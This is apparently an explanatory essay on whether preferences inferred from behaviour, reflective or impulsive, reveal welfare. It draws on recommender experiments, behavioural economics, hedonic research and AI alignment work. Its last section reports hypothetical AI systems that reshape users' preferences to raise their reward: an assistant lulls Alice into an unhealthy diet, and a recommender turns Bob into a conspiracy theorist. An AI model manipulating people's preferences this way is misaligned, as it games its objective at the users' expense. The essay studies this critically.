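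One study looked at people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent of them used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. After allowing for how many images people had seen, saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted a higher chance of this change, while clicking on images and browsing many topics lightly predicted a lower chance of it. This is evidence that the amount of activity alone is a misleading guide to retention.

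Wang and colleagues also found that people whose sessions lasted more than 20 minutes returned sooner than the others, with a median gap about 2.7 hours shorter. They suggest that deeper activity leads to longer sessions, then faster return and better retention, though they note that the evidence is observational. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, quick returns come from impulse. The faster return could therefore count for or against longer sessions, depending on which model the observer uses.

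In randomised tests, rewarding recommendations that led to deeper sessions increased the number of "successful sessions" by 0.36 per cent, time spent by 0.10 per cent and weekly users by about 0.1 per cent. A session counts as successful if the person takes at least one action, such as searching, saving an image or opening one for a closer look.

Another reward penalised images that people opened and left almost at once. The first version improved the overall figures, but in a longer test less regular users were becoming less active, so the researchers set a shorter time limit for them. The revised version increased successful sessions by 0.16 per cent and time spent by 0.35 per cent, and people hid or reported fewer images. Hiding and reporting were the closest measures in the tests to users' own judgement of what they saw. Wang and colleagues report no measure of satisfaction or wellbeing.

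Someone who returns every evening to plan a new kitchen and someone who opens the app whenever they are bored both count as retained. Both may also save images and explore related ones, so the downstream rewards don't separate them either. Pinterest could learn more by randomly choosing some users of each version of the recommender and offering them a daily limit that takes effect the next day. If the new version increased both visits and the share of these users who set a limit, it would probably be strengthening a habit or impulse they wanted to resist. If visits rose but demand for limits did not, value would be a more plausible explanation, although people who didn't foresee their own impulses wouldn't ask for a limit either.

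## Which of a person's rewards counts as welfare

Suppose all this evidence let an observer learn both of a person's rewards exactly. For the dieter choosing a snack, a doughnut has an impulsive reward of 1 and a reflective reward of −1, while a kale smoothie has an impulsive reward of 0 and a reflective reward of 1. The observer would still have to decide how much each reward counts towards the dieter's welfare.

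If only the reflective reward counts, the kale is better by 2. If both count equally, it is better by 1. If the impulsive reward counts three times as much, the doughnut is better by 1. That last weighting explains why a dieter with a ψ of 3 eats the doughnut. But an observer who judges welfare by the weights that explain behaviour will always conclude that people do what is best for them, apart from random slips. To conclude anything else, the observer needs a reason to favour one of the rewards.

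### The case for the reflective reward

Economists usually count the reflective reward as welfare. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, who helped make present bias a standard explanation of procrastination, judged procrastinators' welfare from an imaginary moment before their first decision, when everything is still in the future. In the late-night example, this sets the present-bias factor b to 1, so a late night counts as bad for the present-biased person even though it looks better to them than bed at eleven.

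One argument for this standpoint is that the person shares it most of the time. At breakfast, or a week earlier, they would choose the early night, and they disagree only when the video is about to start. Regret the next morning is weaker evidence than it seems, because by then the pleasure is over and only the tiredness is left. Even someone for whom the late night was worth it may wish they had gone to bed earlier.

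*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes *revealed preferences*, the tastes that would explain what a person does, from *normative preferences*, which represent the person's actual interests. Beshears and colleagues expect the two to differ more often when people choose passively, face complex options, have little experience of those options, are targeted by marketing, or have to weigh the present against the future. At least two of these conditions hold when an app automatically starts the next episode late at night. The list helps an observer decide when to distrust a choice, but it doesn't show that the reflective ranking deserves more trust, a conclusion that needs four premises.

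1. The reflective system ranks the person's options, and irrelevant details of the situation don't change the ranking.
2. When impulse and reflection disagree, the reflective ranking has authority and the impulse is interference.
3. Whatever comes higher in that ranking is better for the person.
4. The product that the observer wants to judge did not create the ranking.

### Whether there is a ranking to find

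Economists who use *preference purification* attribute a person's inconsistent choices to faulty reasoning and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the faults. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) dispute the assumption that everyone has consistent underlying preferences to recover. They argue that the method treats a human being as a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how the agent inside would arrive at its preferences.

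In one thought experiment, Joe takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner has the same tastes and feelings as Joe, but also perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would improve his health, but he may still be unable to tell how much health a given amount of enjoyment is worth. If his reasons don't settle which to choose, he can take the more prominent one without making an error in reasoning. His choices then depend on the layout just as Joe's do, and there is no hidden ranking of cake and fruit for whoever arranges the counter to follow.

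Dividing the mind into two systems doesn't solve this problem. As Infante and colleagues point out, the reflective system is thought to have evolved later than the impulsive one, which could already produce reasonably successful behaviour. The reflective system may mainly help with difficult problems and be unable to rank every option by itself. An observer who fits a reflective reward function assumes that the system can rank them all, because a reward function assigns a number to every option.

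Choices made in advance can be unstable too. In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. An observer who infers the reflective system's reward from advance choices would therefore get different estimates depending on when the workers chose.

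Some people may have a settled ranking even if the critique is right. Infante and colleagues accept that a household that pays more than necessary for identical energy has made a mistake. They also think a two-system model may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. Someone who sets the same phone limit every week and keeps overriding it looks more like those drug users than like Joe. But the observer needs this kind of evidence for each person, and can't assume a ranking exists just because the model includes one.

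*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It relies on *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but the dieter could be consistent by choosing kale on both days or doughnuts on both, and consistency alone doesn't favour either option.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest alternative called *regularisation*. An adviser can adjust someone's inconsistent choices so that they fit a simple model, without claiming to have discovered what the person truly prefers. Inverse reinforcement learning could work the same way, but its output would then not justify telling people they are mistaken about what they want.

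### Counting only choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid choosing between the two systems. Under their rule, roughly, x is better than y for a person who never chooses y when x is available. They show that, of all the rules that never overrule a choice, theirs ranks the most options.

To apply the rule, the observer separates what the person gets from the circumstances in which they choose. Suppose the dieter will have a snack on Tuesday. If they choose on Monday, they order kale, but if they choose on Tuesday, they take the doughnut. They choose each snack when the other is available, so the rule ranks neither above the other. It does rank a fresh doughnut above a stale one if the dieter never takes the stale one when the fresh one is available.

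We can work out when the rule gives no answer about late nights. We ignore random mistakes and assume the video is worth 10, b is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. If c is how bad a tired morning is, the person chooses the late night at breakfast when 10 is more than 0.9c, and at eleven that night when 10 is more than 0.45c.

| Cost of a tired morning | Choice at breakfast | Choice at eleven | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
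| Below 11.1 | Late night | Late night | Late night is better |
| Between 11.1 and 22.2 | Early night | Late night | None |
| Above 22.2 | Early night | Early night | Early night is better |

The present-biased person loses 20 from a tired morning, so the welfare rule can't determine whether their late nights make them better off. It fails to rank the options in exactly the cases where present bias changes what people do. Random choice makes this worse, because someone who stays up on 73 nights in 100 chooses each option some of the time, and under the Boltzmann rule everyone chooses every option some of the time. Taken literally, the welfare rule would then rank nothing. To rank the options, the observer would have to dismiss the rarer choices as mistakes, which means overruling them.

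Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their rule can't settle everything and suggest refining it. As Infante and colleagues explain, one refinement discards "suspect" choices, those made when something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a decision. If the observer discards the choice made at eleven, the rule favours the early night. But the breakfast choice may be suspect too, because someone who has just slept well may not appreciate how much they will need to unwind that evening. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim writes that he no longer agrees with everything in his earlier work, including the work with Rangel.

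### When the impulse is better than the plan

A lawyer plans to work until midnight every night, but at nine she feels an urge to ring a friend. If work has the same two rewards as the kale, and the phone call the same two as the doughnut, the model makes the same predictions about her as about the dieter. It predicts that she will resolve in the morning to work, give in at nine, and might pay for an app that blocks her calls.

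An assistant that treats the reflective reward as welfare would help her block them. Yet if she has hardly spoken to anyone for months, most people would say the call is better for her. The same problem is more serious when someone with an eating disorder plans to skip lunch but gives in to hunger. Wanting to restrict oneself can be a sign that one has impulses to restrain, but it doesn't show that the restriction is wise.

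A defender of the reflective reward can reply that these plans are not truly reflective. If the lawyer were rested and thought about her whole life, she might want to ring her friend. This may well be true, but it changes the meaning of "reflective". An observer can estimate the reward behind the lawyer's actual plans from her advance choices and the limits she sets. The ranking she would have under ideal conditions has a better claim to authority, but the observer may learn very little about it from her behaviour under ordinary conditions.

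### Pleasure, preferences and other goods

To judge that the call is good for the lawyer, we need a standard other than her present ranking. The usual options are what she would want if her errors were corrected (a *preference* theory), pleasure (a *hedonist* theory), and goods such as friendship and health (an *objective-list* theory).

| Theory | Why a late night might be bad for someone | A standard objection |
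|---|---|---|
| Preference | They would rather have an early one | People can want what is bad for them |
| Hedonist | The tiredness outweighs the enjoyment | A life of pleasant illusions could be ideal |
| Objective-list | It damages their health or friendships | The goods on the list may mean nothing to them |

Only a preference theory could identify welfare with a reward function inferred from choices, and even that is controversial. Infante and colleagues discuss the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who argues that satisfying preferences does not constitute wellbeing, however informed and rational the preferences are. People often prefer what they think is good for them, which makes their preferences useful evidence. But they also act on false beliefs, and sometimes they knowingly put something else before their own interests. Someone who sits up all night with a sick friend may be following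 their considered judgement perfectly and still be worse off for it. (Infante and colleagues first presented Hausman as endorsing preference purification, then acknowledged in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that he doesn't fully do so.)

The theories also disagree about impulse. A hedonist counts the pleasure of a doughnut whichever system produced the desire for it. Infante and colleagues describe a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. They argue that the child's wish is not a mistake, because it is a real desire for something pleasant. A hedonist parent could agree and still limit the chocolate to spare the child greater discomfort later. On an objective-list theory, neither system's desires determine what is good for a person, so the lawyer needs friends even if no part of her wants them.

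### What people choose and what they feel

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished two meanings of utility that economists tend to merge. *Decision utility* is the weight that an outcome has in a person's choices, and *experienced utility* is how good or bad the person feels from moment to moment. Inverse reinforcement learning infers decision utility, but a hedonist measures welfare by experienced utility, added up over time.

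In 1993 Kahneman and colleagues showed that people's choices can conflict with their welfare even without temptation. Volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for a further 30 seconds while the water became slightly less cold. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and some more, yet about two-thirds chose to repeat it. They seem to have relied on memory, which gives a lot of weight to the end of an experience and little to its length. An observer who treated the choice as a measure of welfare would conclude that the extra pain was good for them, and attributing the choice to an impulsive system wouldn't correct that error.

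Reports of happiness can also be unreliable. Infante and colleagues cite research on the *focusing illusion*, in which people judging their lives as a whole give too much weight to whatever has their attention. A survey about screen time might therefore make screen time seem more important to people's happiness than it is.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that reward divides further into *wanting*, the pull of something on behaviour, and *liking*, the pleasure of having it. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain no longer sought food and would have starved without help, but they still showed the facial reactions that go with pleasure when researchers put sugar in their mouths. Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed that addiction can strengthen wanting without strengthening liking.

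For a hedonist, the value of videos that someone watches on impulse depends on how much the person likes them, but the strength of the impulse shows only how much the person wants to watch them.

### What brain data could add

Measurements of the brain might seem able to settle such questions. Louis Zhu (2025), in *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?*, examines what this would require. The paper is a conceptual analysis and reports no experiments. It starts from the finding that bursts of dopamine activity resemble a quantity in reinforcement learning called the *prediction error*:

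δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value the person expected, and V(s′) is the value they now expect from the next state. If nothing of value follows, a video with a reward of 9 gives an error of −1 when the person expected 10, and a video with a reward of 2 gives an error of +1 when they expected 1. A company that chose videos for the strongest burst of dopamine would pick the second, although the person gets far more reward from the first. Once the person has learned what predicts a reward, the burst also moves from the reward to the predictor, so a notification might produce a larger burst than the video.

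Even a signal that tracked value accurately would leave the choice between rewards open. Louis Zhu considers a model in which people act on

λ × (long-run utility) + (1 − λ) × (short-run utility)

and a cue, such as the smell of doughnuts, lowers λ. With the dieter's two rewards as the two utilities, the dieter chooses kale when λ is 0.5, because the kale scores 0.5 and the doughnut 0. When λ is 0.2, the doughnut wins by 0.6 to 0.2. A brain scan might show that λ had fallen, which would be useful evidence about why the dieter gave in. But the same fall in λ would lead the lawyer to ring her friend, and the scan would not show that one lapse was bad and the other good.

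Louis Zhu concludes that brain data can support a claim about welfare only under several conditions. The signal must reliably measure the quantity in question. Researchers must rule out, or at least acknowledge, other models that fit the same data but imply a different conclusion. They must also state and defend their standard of welfare. For addiction, brain data could strengthen the argument that some drug use is a mistake, but couldn't establish that quitting is better for everyone than controlled use.

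### The contented heavy user

Someone who watches 19 videos a night may be happy with that. At breakfast they look forward to the evening's videos, they set no limits, and they have no regrets. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for this, since they don't assume that every appeal to the impulsive system makes people worse off. They add that a bowl of nuts is a problem for only some people.

Preference theories give this person no reason to stop staying up late. Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives the same answer if the person chooses the late night at every time of day. A hedonist would ask whether the evenings are as enjoyable as the person thinks, and a believer in objective goods might worry about lost sleep or neglected friends. If the person gets plenty of sleep and time with friends, no theory gives an outsider much reason to interfere.

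An observer could easily confuse this contented person with a naive one, who sets no limits because they expect to stop after ten videos. One way to tell them apart is to ask both in the morning how many videos they will watch. The contented person should be roughly right and still be looking forward to watching them. But a person who became contented because the app changed what they want would give the same answer.

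### Preferences that the product has shaped

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study such changes. They give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that calming her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied with an unhealthy diet, an outcome that would have horrified her original self.

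Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to analyse these cases. The person's reward function depends on their *cognitive state*, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI system's actions can change that state. The same event can then have different rewards depending on the cognitive state from which the person evaluates it.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob initially assigns −100 to each step in which a system exposes him to conspiracy theories. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who assigns +100 to each such step. If the system scores each step by the reward Bob has at the time, three steps of exposure total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than it would get by leaving him alone. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over many steps come close to following this rule, because each click reflects the user's state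 at that moment. The paper compares this rule with seven others.

| Which reward counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The one the person has at each moment | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| The final one | Ignores every earlier objection to the influence |
| The initial one | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| The ones the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on those |
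| The one at each moment, if the system leaves the person's preferences to develop as they would have without it | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| The present one, looking only one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait |
| A single reward chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to justify the choice |
| All of them, each doing at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

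Treating the reflective reward as welfare means choosing a single reward as the correct one. Carroll and colleagues don't object to this if the choice leads to good behaviour, but they consider it difficult to make in complex settings. Choosing a single reward also doesn't prevent unwanted changes. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and continues to do so after he finds that he dislikes the life, with a reward of −10 at every step.

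The system produced Bob's later preferences, but that alone doesn't show that his original ones should count instead. People also come to love music through a teacher, or exercise through a coach who had to push them at first. Carroll and colleagues show that the same reward numbers can fit a different story in which the influence looks desirable, so the reward functions alone may not be enough to tell whether a change was legitimate. It might matter, for example, whether the person understood what was happening and could have stopped it, but that needs an argument.

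The last rule in the table resembles Bernheim and Rangel's, which ranks two options only if no choice contradicts the ranking. This rule allows a system to act only if no version of the person would rather it had done nothing. Suppose the heavy user once spent their evenings reading and would have hated the idea of giving that up, but now prefers videos. Both versions of the user might welcome an app that helped them find what they were looking for more quickly. But they disagree about whether the app should keep drawing the user away from books, so under this rule it shouldn't, even though the current version would be sorry to see it stop.
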